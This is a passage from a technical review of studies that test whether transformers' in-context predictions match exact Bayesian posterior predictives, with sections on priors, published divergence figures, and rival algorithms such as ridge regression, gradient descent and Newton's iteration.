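They then tested the networks at noise levels of about 0.5, 2 and 4, without changing the reference's prior. The reference started with the wrong estimate of the noise level but moved to the correct one as examples came in. When the shift was large, the transformers' predicted uncertainty differed from the reference's, and the difference was greater for the transformer trained on fewer tasks. At a noise level of 4, that transformer gave much the same answers as on ordinary tasks. Tests on the training distribution had not revealed this.

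### Disagreement where there are no observations

In *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026) compared a transformer's predictions of house prices across the Sacramento area with those of a Gaussian process. They fitted the Gaussian process to prices per square foot, with longitude and latitude as inputs. They then trained a 32-layer transformer on synthetic data from the fitted process and gave it the real sales as context. Both models produced a mean, a 5% quantile and a 95% quantile at each point of a 100 × 100 grid.

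Most of the 10,000 grid points have no sale, so no loss can be computed there, but the network's predictions can still be compared with those of the exact process. The maps look alike except in areas with no sales nearby. In those areas the exact process returns to its prior, which with the published parameters means that its mean returns to the average price and its two quantiles lie about 1.76 standard deviations of the price data below and above that average. The network's predictions did not follow the exact process closely there.

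The network probably makes these errors at remote points because training rarely included such points, so errors there added little to the average loss. A test on held-out sales would also include few remote points, because sales tend to occur near other sales. The comparison is only by eye, with no measure of the distance between the network's predictions and the reference at near or remote points. The Gaussian process is exact only for its parameters, which were fitted to the same data, so the maps show agreement with that process and not with the true distribution of prices.

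In synthetic tests, Kang and colleagues measured the total variation distance between the network's predictions and the exact ones. They trained on contexts of 64 to 128 examples and tested on contexts of 40 to 200. In one version of the network, each attention layer added up the contributions of all examples, so the sum grew with the number of examples. This version's total variation distance rose sharply outside the training range. It remained stable in a version that divided the contributions by the sum of their weights.

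### Bijections and hidden Markov models

Agarwal and colleagues rely mainly on the entropy difference. One of their tasks resembles the rotation problem, but with V = 20 symbols and only random bijections. If the next input is new and the context contains k − 1 different pairs, the exact prediction is

P(output is y | context) = 1/(V − k + 1) for each unused y, and 0 for each used y

The entropy of the exact posterior at the kth prediction is log₂(V − k + 1), which falls from 4.32 bits for the first prediction to 1 bit for the nineteenth. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ bijections, so the network can't have memorised them. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters differed from the exact entropy by 0.003 bits on average over 2,000 new bijections.

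Entropy alone would be weak evidence of agreement. A network that splits its probability equally between two *used* symbols at the nineteenth prediction has exactly the right entropy but is always wrong. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the structure of their tasks allows few such cases, but they acknowledge that entropy isn't sufficient in general, so they also report KL divergence and total variation. The average KL divergence for new inputs was 0.00082 nats. If this is KL(p ‖ q), the network assigned at most 0.08% of its probability to used symbols on average, so it doesn't typically behave like the network in the example.

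Their hidden Markov models also allow a test on longer sequences. The transformer trained on 20 predictions per sequence, and at that length its average error was 0.000075 bits. The average rose to 0.0125 bits on sequences of 30 and 0.0288 on sequences of 50, including the early positions. If the first 20 positions remained as accurate as before, the last 30 of the longest sequences had an average error of about 0.048 bits, some 640 times the error within the training length.

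Agarwal and colleagues consider the smooth growth in error, with no jump at position 20, strong evidence that the network learned a recursive rule that works at any position. But the exact forward algorithm is as accurate at position 50 as at position 5, so the network's rule at best approximates it. Attention in the last layers mattered most for long sequences. With attention disabled in the top two layers, a network trained in the same way had an error of 0.0016 bits at length 20, but 0.56 at length 30 and 1.79 at length 50.

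Agarwal and colleagues also trained networks without attention. Besides the feed-forward network mentioned earlier, they tried two recurrent networks, the older LSTM and the newer Mamba, which selects what to keep in memory based on the input. Both recurrent networks were larger than the transformer.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Entropy error on bijections (bits) | Entropy error on hidden Markov models (bits) |
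|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, tuned for each task | 2.7 | 0.003 | 0.000075 |
| Transformer, comparison version | 2.7 | 0.007 | 0.049 |
| Mamba | 3.8 | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| LSTM | 4.8 | 0.009 | 0.41 |
| Feed-forward | 2.7 | 1.85 | 0.41 |

A network does not need attention to match the reference closely. Mamba and the LSTM did about as well as the transformer on bijections, and Mamba did better than the comparison transformer on hidden Markov models. The two transformers' results on hidden Markov models differ by a factor of about 650, a much larger gap than the one between Mamba and the comparison transformer. Because the results depend so much on tuning, the LSTM's failure may not be a limit of the architecture, and Agarwal and colleagues restrict some of their conclusions to their training procedure.

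The feed-forward network's published error on bijections, 1.85 bits, matches that of a network that ignores the context. Such a network gives all 20 symbols equal probability, so its entropy is always 4.32 bits. If inputs never repeat, as the paper states, its average error over 19 predictions is 1.11 bits. If the program draws each input at random from all 20, about a third are repeats, for which the exact entropy is zero, and the average error rises to the published figure. The feed-forward network therefore seems to have learned nothing from the context, and the test seems to have included repeats. The paper does list separate KL figures for repeated inputs, where a network that uses the context only has to look up the answer. KL divergence there was below 0.000001 nats, so averaging over all inputs makes the match look better than it is on new ones.

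### Checking the published distances

The published KL divergence and total variation for bijections are inconsistent with each other, as we already found for hidden Markov models. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation can be at most √(KL/2), whichever direction of KL is used. This limit also holds for averages, because the average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average.

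| Test | Average KL (nats) | Largest possible total variation | Largest possible without the factor ½ | Published total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bijections, new inputs | 0.00082 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.027 |
| Hidden Markov models | 0.00011 | 0.0074 | 0.015 | 0.018 |

Agarwal and colleagues don't define total variation, and some programs omit the factor ½ from the sum of absolute differences. Omitting it would explain the figure for bijections but not the one for hidden Markov models, which is too high under either definition.

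The paper labels its KL figures as the divergence from the network to the reference, KL(q ‖ p). For bijections, that divergence is infinite once any symbol has been used, yet the published value is finite. Perhaps the label is reversed, or the program skipped the used symbols or replaced their zero probabilities with a small number. Skipping them makes the result too small, which could also explain the first mismatch, but not the second, because every symbol in these hidden Markov models has a positive probability.

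Even if the total variation figures are the correct ones, they are small, so the transformer was close to the reference in both tests, though exactly how close is uncertain. If total variation on the hidden Markov models was 0.018, defined with the usual factor of ½, the average KL divergence must have been at least 0.00065 nats, about six times the published value.

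## Which prior the comparison assumes

A network's distance from the reference depends on the reference's prior, and so does whether its prediction counts as Bayesian. Suppose a network sees 5 ones in 32 tosses and predicts a one on the next toss with probability 10/42, or 0.238. This is 0.016 bits from the reference for uniformly distributed biases, about seven times as far as a predictor that repeats the raw frequency. But it exactly matches the reference for a Beta(5, 5) prior, which adds 5 to each count instead of 1.

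### Almost any predictor is Bayesian for some prior

Calling a predictor "Bayesian" without specifying a prior excludes very little. Multiplying a predictor's probabilities toss by toss gives a probability for every sequence. If this probability depends only on the numbers of ones and zeros and not on their order, the sequences are *exchangeable*. De Finetti's theorem, published in 1937, shows that any infinite exchangeable sequence has the same distribution as one produced by drawing a bias θ from some prior and then tossing a coin with that bias forever. By Bayes' rule, the predictor's answer for the next toss is then the posterior predictive for that prior, even if nobody intended the predictor to have one.

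The result holds for general observations, not just coins. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) states that coherent exchangeable prediction is equivalent to Bayesian updating on an unknown distribution. *Deep de Finetti* (2023) uses the theorem to interpret a language model's next-word distribution as a posterior predictive, although exchangeability can only be approximate in text because word order matters.

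The predictions also determine the prior uniquely, as *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) explains for sequences of zeros and ones. The probability of k ones in a row is the average of θᵏ under the prior, and these averages together determine the whole prior. They begin 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 for the uniform prior and 1/2, 3/11, 7/44 for Beta(5, 5).

Some predictors have no such prior over coin biases. If a network lowers its probability of a one after seeing a one, no such prior can account for it, and tests of coherence can detect this. The theorem also requires an infinite sequence. If two balls are drawn without replacement from an urn with one red and one black ball, either order is equally likely, but the second ball always differs from the first, which no prior over biases would produce.

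Without exchangeability, calling a network Bayesian rules out even less. If a task can be any process, a prior that puts all its weight on the distribution over sequences that the network defines reproduces every prediction the network makes.

A researcher who chooses the prior after seeing the results can therefore find one that fits almost any of them. In the coin example, the researcher could adjust both numbers in the Beta(5, 5) prior to fit a single prediction, so a match was guaranteed. The match would be evidence only if the same prior, kept fixed, also predicted the network's answers on other contexts.

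It is safer to fix the prior before the comparison. With synthetic data, the training prior is the obvious choice, though even that can be ambiguous.

### One training set, two priors

In their eight-weight regression experiments, Raventós and colleagues trained each transformer on only M weight vectors, drawn from a standard normal distribution. Every sequence had up to 16 examples, with fresh inputs and fresh noise of variance 0.25. The finite-sum formula gives the reference if the prior is the set of M vectors, and ridge regression gives it if the prior is the normal distribution they were drawn from.

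Using either reference alone would be misleading. A network that had perfectly learned a short list of tasks would look like a poor regression method if compared only with ridge regression, and one that solved new tasks as well as possible would look like a failure if compared only with the finite-set reference. When M is extremely large, the two references nearly coincide, so a network that matches one also matches the other.

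With 2¹⁵ (32,768) training tasks, the finite-set reference and ridge regression still differ widely. Picking one weight vector from the list takes 15 bits, and fifteen examples carry about 22 bits of information about the weights. By the sixteenth prediction, the finite-set reference has therefore usually identified the training task, and its squared error is close to the noise variance. Ridge regression's squared error is still about 0.3 above the noise variance.

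With up to about 2⁶ tasks, the network's error on training tasks followed that of the finite-set reference, and the network did poorly on new tasks from the normal distribution. With more tasks, its error moved away from the finite-set reference and towards ridge regression on both kinds of task. The change was gradual, so it didn't show which reference the network would approach with more training data.

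Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of training sequences while keeping the set of tasks fixed. The finite-set reference has the lowest possible training loss, so more data should have brought the network closer to it. This happened with 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ tasks, but beyond a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, more data brought the network closer to ridge regression instead.

The paper calls the network "non-Bayesian" above this threshold because its predictions differ from the posterior predictive for the finite set of tasks it trained on. Its training loss is therefore above the minimum. But its predictions are close to the posterior predictive for the normal prior.

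The network may have used the list but stored it imprecisely. Raventós and colleagues tested this with a third prior that replaced each listed vector with a small normal distribution centred on it. They chose the width that gave the best results on new tasks, and the network still did better. This was a fair test of another prior because the comparison could have gone either way. The result rules out only blurring of the same width around every task.

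They also checked whether the network just needed more training. In a smaller transformer, the threshold was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and it stayed there when training lasted four times as long. When the smaller transformer trained on few tasks, its predictions first approached ridge regression and then turned back towards the finite-set reference. The time before this turn grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks. By this trend, the predictions should also have turned back before the end of the longer run with more than 2¹⁰ tasks, but they did not.

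### A trade-off between fit and simplicity

Training rewards a low loss, yet the network settles on a predictor with a higher one. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) explain this in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* by treating training as a kind of Bayesian inference whose hypotheses are the two reference predictors, one for the finite set of tasks and one for the distribution behind it. The training data favour the finite-set predictor because it fits them better, but a prior that favours simple programs counts against it because it has to store every task.

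In their model, the network's output is a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs. The weight on the finite-set predictor is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

η = γ n^(1−α) ΔL − (K₁^β − K₂^β) log 2

Here n is the number of training steps and ΔL is the finite-set predictor's advantage in average training loss. K₁ is the compressed size in bits of the finite-set predictor, including its table of tasks, and K₂ is the compressed size of the general predictor. The researchers fit α, β and γ to the network's behaviour.

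Early in training, the simplicity term is larger, and the network follows the general predictor. The first term grows with training, and the network switches when the two terms are equal. More tasks make the table longer and usually reduce ΔL, so the switch comes later. If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio of the simplicity penalty to the loss advantage would quadruple the time to the switch. On this account, the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found is the number of tasks above which the switch would come after training ends.

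Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on dice-like urns, linear regression and classification, with 4 to 4,096 tasks. They varied the context length, the number of dimensions and the network's width, giving 72 combinations with 11 training runs each. For each combination, they fitted the three numbers on 80% of the pairs of training time and task count and kept the rest for testing. The formula explained 97% of the variation in the network's predictions in regression, and it fit about as well in the other two settings.

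This account could have failed, because three numbers can't fit an arbitrary pattern across 11 training runs. Removing any of the three also made the fit worse. But the held-out test is weaker than it looks. A network's behaviour changes smoothly during training, so simple interpolation would also have done well if the fitted 80% included other points from the same runs.

Predicting when the switch would happen was a harder test. The formula implies that the time to the switch grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, and it did in runs of up to 10 million steps. In the last two cases, though, the networks moved towards the finite-set predictor more slowly than predicted.

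At a constant learning rate, some networks also stopped partway between the two predictors, although the formula predicts a complete switch. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought them closer to the prediction, though in regression this worked with 500 warm-up steps but not with 5,000. In three classification conditions, the compressed sizes favored the finite-set predictor too little, so Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the general predictor's size by 5.

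The account therefore made predictions that experiments could contradict, and some experiments did. The simplicity prior is harder to contradict because it was not fully fixed in advance. Its strength, β, is estimated from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, separately for each network width, and the factor of 5 is a correction made after the result was known. The equation's form is fixed, which limits how far these choices can make the account fit the results.

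Wurgaft and colleagues also say they refute the claim that, above the threshold, further training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. In their runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the network approached both predictors, but it approached the finite-set one faster. This is compatible with what Raventós and colleagues measured, since the distance to ridge regression still fell. The two groups disagree about unlimited training. The formula predicts an eventual switch whenever the finite-set predictor has a lower loss, but with tens of thousands of tasks the switch could come too late for any practical experiment to observe.

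### Language models against 86 million programs

In both studies, the researchers chose the distribution of training tasks. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) compares language models with a reference whose prior was not used to train them.

The tasks are short programs for a simple machine with a tape of bits. The machine's five instructions move left, move right, flip the current bit, and open and close a loop that repeats while the current bit is 1. Ozelim and Zenil ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions and recorded their outputs. A program with L instructions has a code length of (L + 1) log₂ 6 bits, rounded up, and each extra bit halves the program's prior weight. The code length ranges from 6 bits for one instruction to 37 bits for 13.

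The reference prediction is an average over the finite set of programs that fit the context. Grau-Moya and colleagues sampled programs from a similar machine and could only bound the ideal loss. Enumerating the programs gives an exact prediction, but only for a prior limited to short programs.

Because the tape starts full of zeros, the original machine tends to produce outputs with many zeros, and the first symbol is a one with probability only 0.278. Ozelim and Zenil removed this bias by averaging each prediction with that of a mirror-image machine that swaps zeros and ones.

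They checked the reference against a separate implementation in plain Python, which exactly reproduced the number of programs behind every output for programs of five instructions on all 511 inputs of up to eight bits. They also re-ran a sample of stored programs and confirmed the outputs and halting times. An audit recalculated the stored predictions with independent code and found two errors in the software that built the test sets, neither of which would have shown up in accuracy figures.

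The language models did two kinds of task. In *induction*, they received up to eight input-output pairs from a hidden program and predicted its output for another input. In *continuation*, they received a program's output one symbol at a time and gave probabilities for whether 0, 1 or the end of the output came next. The induction reference averaged only over programs of up to six instructions. Recalculating it with all 86 million programs changed its predictions by an average of 0.028 bits of Jensen–Shannon divergence and did not change the main result.

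The study covered 105 configurations, including several compressed versions of some models. The best configuration answered 92% of the induction questions correctly after eight examples. Only 81 configurations, of 46 models, gave usable probabilities. Ozelim and Zenil scored these 81 by their Jensen–Shannon divergence from the reference. On their scale, the worst possible predictor gets 0, a predictor that outputs the symbols 0, 1 or "end" at random gets 0.5, and the reference gets 1.

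| Predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact reference | 1 |
| Reference predictions averaged over tasks, separately for each amount of evidence | 0.73 |
| Reference predictions averaged over everything | 0.60 |
| gpt-oss-20b, best configuration | 0.53 |
| Random typing | 0.50 |
| Counts of symbol pairs, plus ½ | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.43 |
| Counts of single symbols, plus ½ | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | 0.33 |
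| Worst possible predictor | 0 |

Of the 81 configurations, 78 scored below random typing. GPT-4o was among the three most accurate systems, at 92%, and GPT-5.6 reached 86%, but both models' probabilities were far from the reference's. Both kinds of averaged reference prediction scored higher than every language model, although neither accounts for the individual task. This comparison is unfair, however, because the averages are computed from the reference's own answers, which no language model had.

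The two counting methods use only the symbols in the context, and they scored similarly to the language models. Adding ½ to each count is the exact Bayesian rule for coins with a Beta(½, ½) prior. A predictor can therefore be exactly Bayesian for coins with that prior and still score 0.41 here.

### An undisclosed prior and selected tasks

Ozelim and Zenil told the models that one fixed program had produced the data, but not which machine it ran on, how program length affected the prior, or how the tasks had been selected. A model whose prior was over programs in an ordinary programming language could update perfectly and still be far from the reference. The distance thus combines a difference in priors with any errors in updating, and the experiment can't separate them. Ozelim and Zenil propose repeating the experiment with the machine and prior disclosed, and again with the selection rule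 disclosed as well, but have not yet done so.

The selected tasks also don't follow the prior. Short, simple outputs dominate the prior, so Ozelim and Zenil set quotas for length and complexity to get a more varied test. As a result, other predictors can beat the reference on these tasks. On the continuation tasks, the reference's average log loss was 2.65 bits per symbol, compared with 1.59 for random typing. The language model predicted the actual symbols better than the reference in 39 of 80 configurations. A score below 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that a model predicts worse than chance.

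Much of the mismatch is in where outputs end. Every selected output had at least three symbols, but after two symbols the reference assigned an average probability of 0.82 to the output ending there. This mistake alone adds about 2.5 bits per sequence to its loss. A model that correctly predicted another symbol would score worse for disagreeing with the reference.

Ozelim and Zenil repeated the comparison using only the relative probabilities of 0 and 1. On this measure, 69 of 80 configurations were still further from the reference than equal probabilities were, with an average divergence of 0.121 bits, against 0.057 for equal probabilities. The main result therefore holds in a weaker form, but the full and restricted measures rank the models almost independently (a rank correlation of 0.18). Comparisons between larger and smaller models, or older and newer ones, mostly reflect the probability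 each model assigns to the output ending at a given point.

### Bounds that hold for other priors

A language model could be Bayesian for a prior over programs other than the one the comparison assumes. Ozelim and Zenil note that every computable predictor is optimal under some universal prior, meaning a prior that gives every computable process some weight. They therefore looked for limits that hold for many priors at once.

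The limits follow from the same property of mixtures as Grau-Moya and colleagues' bound. If a rival predictor averages over many processes and gives the reference's distribution a weight w, its total log loss exceeds the reference's by at most log₂(1/w) bits. If it instead averages over deterministic programs and gives a total weight w to those that produce the true output, its total log loss on that output is at most log₂(1/w) bits. With a weight of one in a million, the limit is about 20 bits, however long the sequence. These limits apply only to the continuation tasks, where each symbol is revealed before the next prediction.

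Ozelim and Zenil calculated the total loss for 23,998 combinations of configuration and sequence. The loss exceeded 10 bits in 86.7% of them and 20 bits in 39.3%. A different prior can explain a loss above 20 bits only if it gives the true output a weight below one in a million.

That weight is not unusual for a prior over programs. The sequences average 6.5 predictions, so the reference's loss is about 17 bits per sequence, against about 22 for the language models. The reference is Bayesian by construction, and its loss would also often exceed 10 bits. The longest programs in the enumeration have code lengths of 37 bits, and translating between two machines can add a similar number of bits. Since no sequence has more than nine predictions, a large but finite penalty remains possible.

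A total loss that kept growing at a steady rate would be stronger evidence, because that can't happen under any prior that gives the true output positive weight. The language models' loss on the second four predictions was still 75% of their loss on the first four, but most of it came from predicting whether the output would end, where the loss didn't decline at all. The loss from predicting 0 or 1 fell to 42% of its earlier level, as it might for a Bayesian predictor that was learning the program.

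The steady loss on endings may have little to do with inference about programs. The median model gave the end marker, a full stop, a probability of 0.44 before the first symbol, when no output could end. Ozelim and Zenil suggest that habits from chat formatting may be responsible, but they did not test this directly.

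## Telling Bayesian prediction from near-equivalent algorithms

A network can closely match the reference's predictions while computing them differently. Suppose the network's average squared distance from the reference is 0.01, and a *rival algorithm*, a different procedure with similar predictions, is only 0.001 from the reference. The network could then be an imperfect version of either one, so its small distance from the reference is no reason to prefer the reference over the rival. The previous section covered rivals that are Bayesian with a different prior. Other rivals, such as a few steps of gradient descent, don't use a prior.

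As a working rule, the network must be much closer to the reference than the rival is, on contexts chosen to separate the rival from the reference. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between the network's predictions and the reference's, and Δ the same difference between the rival's and the reference's. By the triangle inequality, the network differs from the rival by at least Δ − ε, so if ε is less than half of Δ, the network is closer to the reference than to the rival. For mean squared differences, the factor is four instead of two. KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, but between similar predictions it behaves much like a squared distance, so a factor of four is a sensible minimum there too.

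The rule can exclude only alternative algorithms that a researcher has thought of and measured. It never excludes an algorithm that stays closer to the reference than the network does.

### Two priors for a coin

The Jeffreys prior for a coin, Beta(½, ½), adds ½ to each count where the uniform prior adds 1. After a single toss that comes up 1, the probability of another 1 is 2/3 under the uniform prior and 3/4 under the Jeffreys prior, a KL divergence of 0.025 bits. After 5 ones in 32 tosses, the probabilities are 0.176 and 0.167, and the divergence is only about 0.0005 bits. A network that is 0.0005 bits from the uniform-prior reference on such contexts could be using either prior.

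The divergence between the two priors' predictions depends on the share of ones in the context as well as its length. After 32 ones in a row, the divergence is 0.0077 bits, about 16 times as large as after 5 ones in 32 symbols. After 16 ones in 32, both priors give a probability of exactly one half, so even a perfect measurement couldn't separate them. A test set should therefore include short contexts and contexts made up mostly of one symbol.

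Feder and Urbanke's coin transformer passes this test on ordinary contexts. Its total KL divergence from the uniform-prior reference over 256 predictions was 0.0031 bits. A Jeffreys predictor's total is about 0.2 bits, roughly 65 times as much, and approaches log₂ π − log₂ e ≈ 0.209 as the sequence grows. Most of the Jeffreys total comes from the early tosses, so a test limited to long contexts would have far less power.

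### Ridge regression and its rivals

In linear regression, the eigenvalues of XᵀX measure how much the inputs in the context vary in each direction. In a direction with eigenvalue s, ridge regression with penalty λ keeps the fraction s/(s + λ) of the least-squares weight. One gradient descent step on ½‖y − Xw‖² from zero weights, with step size η, keeps the fraction ηs.

Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 is the Bayesian choice when the noise and the weights both have variance 1. If every eigenvalue is 10, it keeps 10/11 = 0.909, and so does the gradient step with a step size of 1/11. The two methods then give identical predictions for every query, whatever the outputs in the context. Where an eigenvalue is 1, ridge regression keeps 0.5 and the gradient step keeps 0.09. Uneven inputs therefore separate the two methods, but adding more test prompts with even inputs would not. Random inputs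 are usually uneven enough. With 8 weights and 16 standard normal examples, the eigenvalues typically range from about 2 to about 40.

Other competing algorithms differ from ridge regression in other directions. The table gives the average squared difference in a single weight for a context with eigenvalues of 0.1, 1 and 10.

| Rival | Eigenvalue 0.1 | Eigenvalue 1 | Eigenvalue 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
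| Least squares | 9.09 | 0.500 | 0.009 |
| Ridge regression with penalty 2 | 0.021 | 0.056 | 0.006 |
| One gradient step of size 0.0909 | 0.074 | 0.335 | 0 |
| 100 gradient steps of size 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| Six Newton iterations | 0.079 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| Always zero | 0.091 | 0.500 | 0.909 |

Least squares is far from the reference in directions where the inputs vary little, because it fits the noise there. It comes close to the reference once the context is long and all eigenvalues are large. A wrong penalty matters most where the eigenvalue is comparable to the penalty, but even doubling the penalty changes the weight only slightly.

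Gradient descent that stops early behaves much like ridge regression. Each step multiplies the remaining error in a direction by 1 − ηs, so the weights along directions with large eigenvalues converge first and the others stay close to zero. In two of the three columns, a hundred small steps come closer to the reference than ridge regression with a doubled penalty does. A researcher who tested only a single step would have ruled out a much weaker alternative.

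Newton's iteration builds an approximate inverse M of S = XᵀX by repeating M ← 2M − MSM, and uses the weights MXᵀy. Each iteration squares the relative error in every direction, so it needs far fewer iterations than gradient descent needs steps. In the table, the iteration starts from M = S/100. After six iterations it nearly matches ridge regression at eigenvalue 1 but has fitted almost nothing at 0.1. No single eigenvalue separates the reference from all of these methods, so the test contexts need a wide range of eigenvalues.

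Nearest-neighbour smoothing predicts the average output of the few examples whose inputs are closest to the query. On linear tasks it is easy to distinguish from ridge regression, because doubling the query doubles the ridge prediction, while an average of outputs can never exceed the largest output in the context. It is harder to distinguish from Bayesian prediction on tasks where nearby inputs have similar outputs, such as Gaussian processes with many examples.

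When the outputs have no noise, gradient descent started from zero and Newton's iteration both converge to the minimum-norm solution, which is the reference. Once they have converged, their predictions can't be told apart from the reference's on any context.

### The first comparisons

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) was among the first papers to compare a trained transformer with a list of candidate algorithms. Its main network had 16 layers and learned noiseless regression with eight weights from prompts of 40 examples. The paper compared the network with each candidate by the squared difference between their predictions, and also by their implied weights. For least squares, the squared difference in predictions divided by the number of weights was at most 0.01 at almost every context length. One gradient step, one pass of stochastic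 gradient descent and ridge regression with a positive penalty all fitted less well, and nearest neighbours fitted worst.

Least squares is the Bayesian answer on noiseless data, so this result couldn't show which of the two descriptions was better. Akyürek and colleagues therefore added noise and varied the variances of the noise and the weights. They averaged the differences over contexts with fewer examples than weights, where the candidates disagree most. The penalty that best matched the network rose with the ratio of noise variance to weight variance, and in every setting it was the penalty with the lowest Bayes risk. This is good evidence against plain least squares and against any fixed penalty, but the comparison covered only a handful of penalties and doesn't rule out values between them.

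Their experiments with smaller networks show why a ranking of candidate algorithms should be reported with the distance to each. On noiseless data, networks with one layer were closest to a single gradient step, those with two to four layers to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. But although a gradient step was the nearest candidate for the one-layer networks, it was not close in absolute terms.

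A month later, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed that transformers learn gradient descent. They simplified the network to a single layer of linear self-attention, which omits the softmax, and set its weights by hand so that it performed one gradient step. They then trained such layers on noiseless tasks with ten weights and ten examples. To compare the trained layers with gradient descent, they tuned its step size on 10,000 tasks and tested on another 10,000. They measured the distance between the two predictions and the angle between their derivatives with respect to the query. The match was almost perfect across five random seeds.

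Similar predictions can come from different algorithms, so von Oswald and colleagues ran two more tests. After a correction for scale, a layer with weights halfway between the trained and hand-built ones had the same loss as both. When the inputs were larger than in training, the trained layer and the gradient step got worse in the same way.

The layer was nevertheless a poor Bayesian predictor. Ten noiseless examples determine ten weights, so the Bayesian reference has no error, while the best single gradient step leaves about half the error of a predictor that always answers zero. The layer probably lacked the capacity to do better, since *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that one step is the best a single layer of this kind can do. The match is therefore weak evidence about what a larger network would learn when it can implement a better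 algorithm.

Deeper networks, with two and five layers, had lower errors than the same number of plain gradient steps. A variant of gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++ matched these networks closely. GD++ also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for uneven eigenvalues. For the five-layer network, it had ten adjustable parameters, a step size and a correction strength for each layer. Some of the improvement in fit would come from this flexibility alone, although GD++ also tracked the network on inputs and weights outside the training range.

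### Newton's iteration and the limits of final predictions

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued against gradient descent as the algorithm transformers use for this task. Their 12-layer transformer learned noiseless tasks with 20 weights. Its final output nearly equals least squares, but so do the outputs of Newton's iteration and gradient descent once they have converged, so the final output can't show which algorithm the transformer uses. To see how the predictions develop inside the network, they froze it after training, fitted a new output layer to each hidden layer, and treated the layers as steps of an algorithm.

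Each layer was matched to the number of Newton iterations, and the number of gradient steps, that gave the most similar errors. From layer 3 to layer 9, each additional layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

In a second test, the input covariance had ten eigenvalues of 100 and ten of 1, in directions that changed from prompt to prompt. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps to converge. The transformer still performed like Newton's iteration run for 21 steps, the same number as when the eigenvalues were all equal. A 12-layer network can't plausibly fit 2,000 gradient steps into one pass, so this result is strong evidence against plain gradient descent.

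BFGS, another method that uses curvature, fitted the layers about as regularly as Newton's iteration did, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. They also note later work by other researchers on a variant of gradient descent that imitates Newton's iteration, so the two labels overlap more than the debate suggests.

Fu and colleagues' similarity measure also has a weakness. It is the cosine of the angle between two lists of errors, so it ignores the size of the errors. Any two methods that have barely begun to learn will both predict values near zero, so their errors point in the same direction even if the methods are different. Fu and colleagues report that they reached the same conclusion using distances between implied weights. Repeating the experiment would also require a smaller starting matrix than the one printed in the paper, because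 the printed constant makes the weight in the direction of the largest eigenvalue zero after one iteration, and it stays zero.

### Do transformers learn least squares?

Some researchers have disputed that transformers learn any of these methods. In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) trained a transformer on noiseless tasks with 20 weights, drawing all the training inputs from a 10-dimensional subspace. The transformer failed when the inputs also varied outside that subspace, whereas least squares works for inputs in any direction. The researchers concluded that the transformer had not learned least squares or any similar rule.

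The exact posterior mean would also have passed this test, because the prior covered all 20 weights. The failure is therefore equally evidence against the claim that the network applies the Bayesian rule to any input. The network could still match the posterior mean on the training distribution, which never included such inputs.

Hill and colleagues report very similar results when they restricted the weights instead of the inputs. A prior confined to a 10-dimensional subspace gives no probability to weights outside it, so the Bayesian reference would fail on such weights too. This result is therefore evidence against least squares but not against Bayesian prediction. The same training prior can also distinguish the two explanations without any change of distribution. After ten noiseless examples, the reference recovers the weights exactly, while minimum-norm least squares still misses about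 half of their squared length.

Hill and colleagues add that even on familiar inputs the network's error levels off orders of magnitude above that of least squares. On noiseless data with enough examples, least squares has zero error apart from rounding, so the ratio would be enormous for any trained network. The separation rule depends on how the network's error compares with the distances between the candidates.

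In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) distinguish the statistical goal of coming close to the Bayes-optimal estimate on noisy or incomplete data from the numerical goal of reaching the precision of the computer's arithmetic on every problem. They trained transformers with up to 64 layers on problems with 20 equations and 5 unknowns. Accuracy first improved with depth faster than gradient descent improves with steps, then levelled off at a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent reached an error almost a million times smaller.

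One cause is multiplication, which all of these algorithms need. Liu and colleagues prove that a single layer of ordinary softmax attention can't square its inputs exactly, and eight-layer transformers still had an error of about 10⁻⁶ on a multiplication task. They taught networks to perform individual gradient steps almost to machine precision by using other architectures and a special training procedure.

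An error of 10⁻⁸ is negligible beside the distances in the table above, so it doesn't weaken a claim about predictions on noisy tasks. A more damaging result is that the transformer's mean squared error rose by a factor of 10⁸ when they made the target values ten times as large as in training. Least squares, ridge regression and a fixed number of gradient steps all give predictions proportional to the targets, so their squared errors would rise by a factor of only 100. The network therefore doesn't compute any of these rules over that range.

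Other work proves that a transformer with suitable weights can implement particular algorithms. Akyürek and colleagues give constructions for gradient steps and ridge updates, and Fu and colleagues give one for k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, a 2026 paper, constructs the closed-form least-squares solution for simple regression with masked linear self-attention. These proofs give a reason to test for a rival algorithm, but they don't show that training produces it.

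### Choosing a task family or averaging over families

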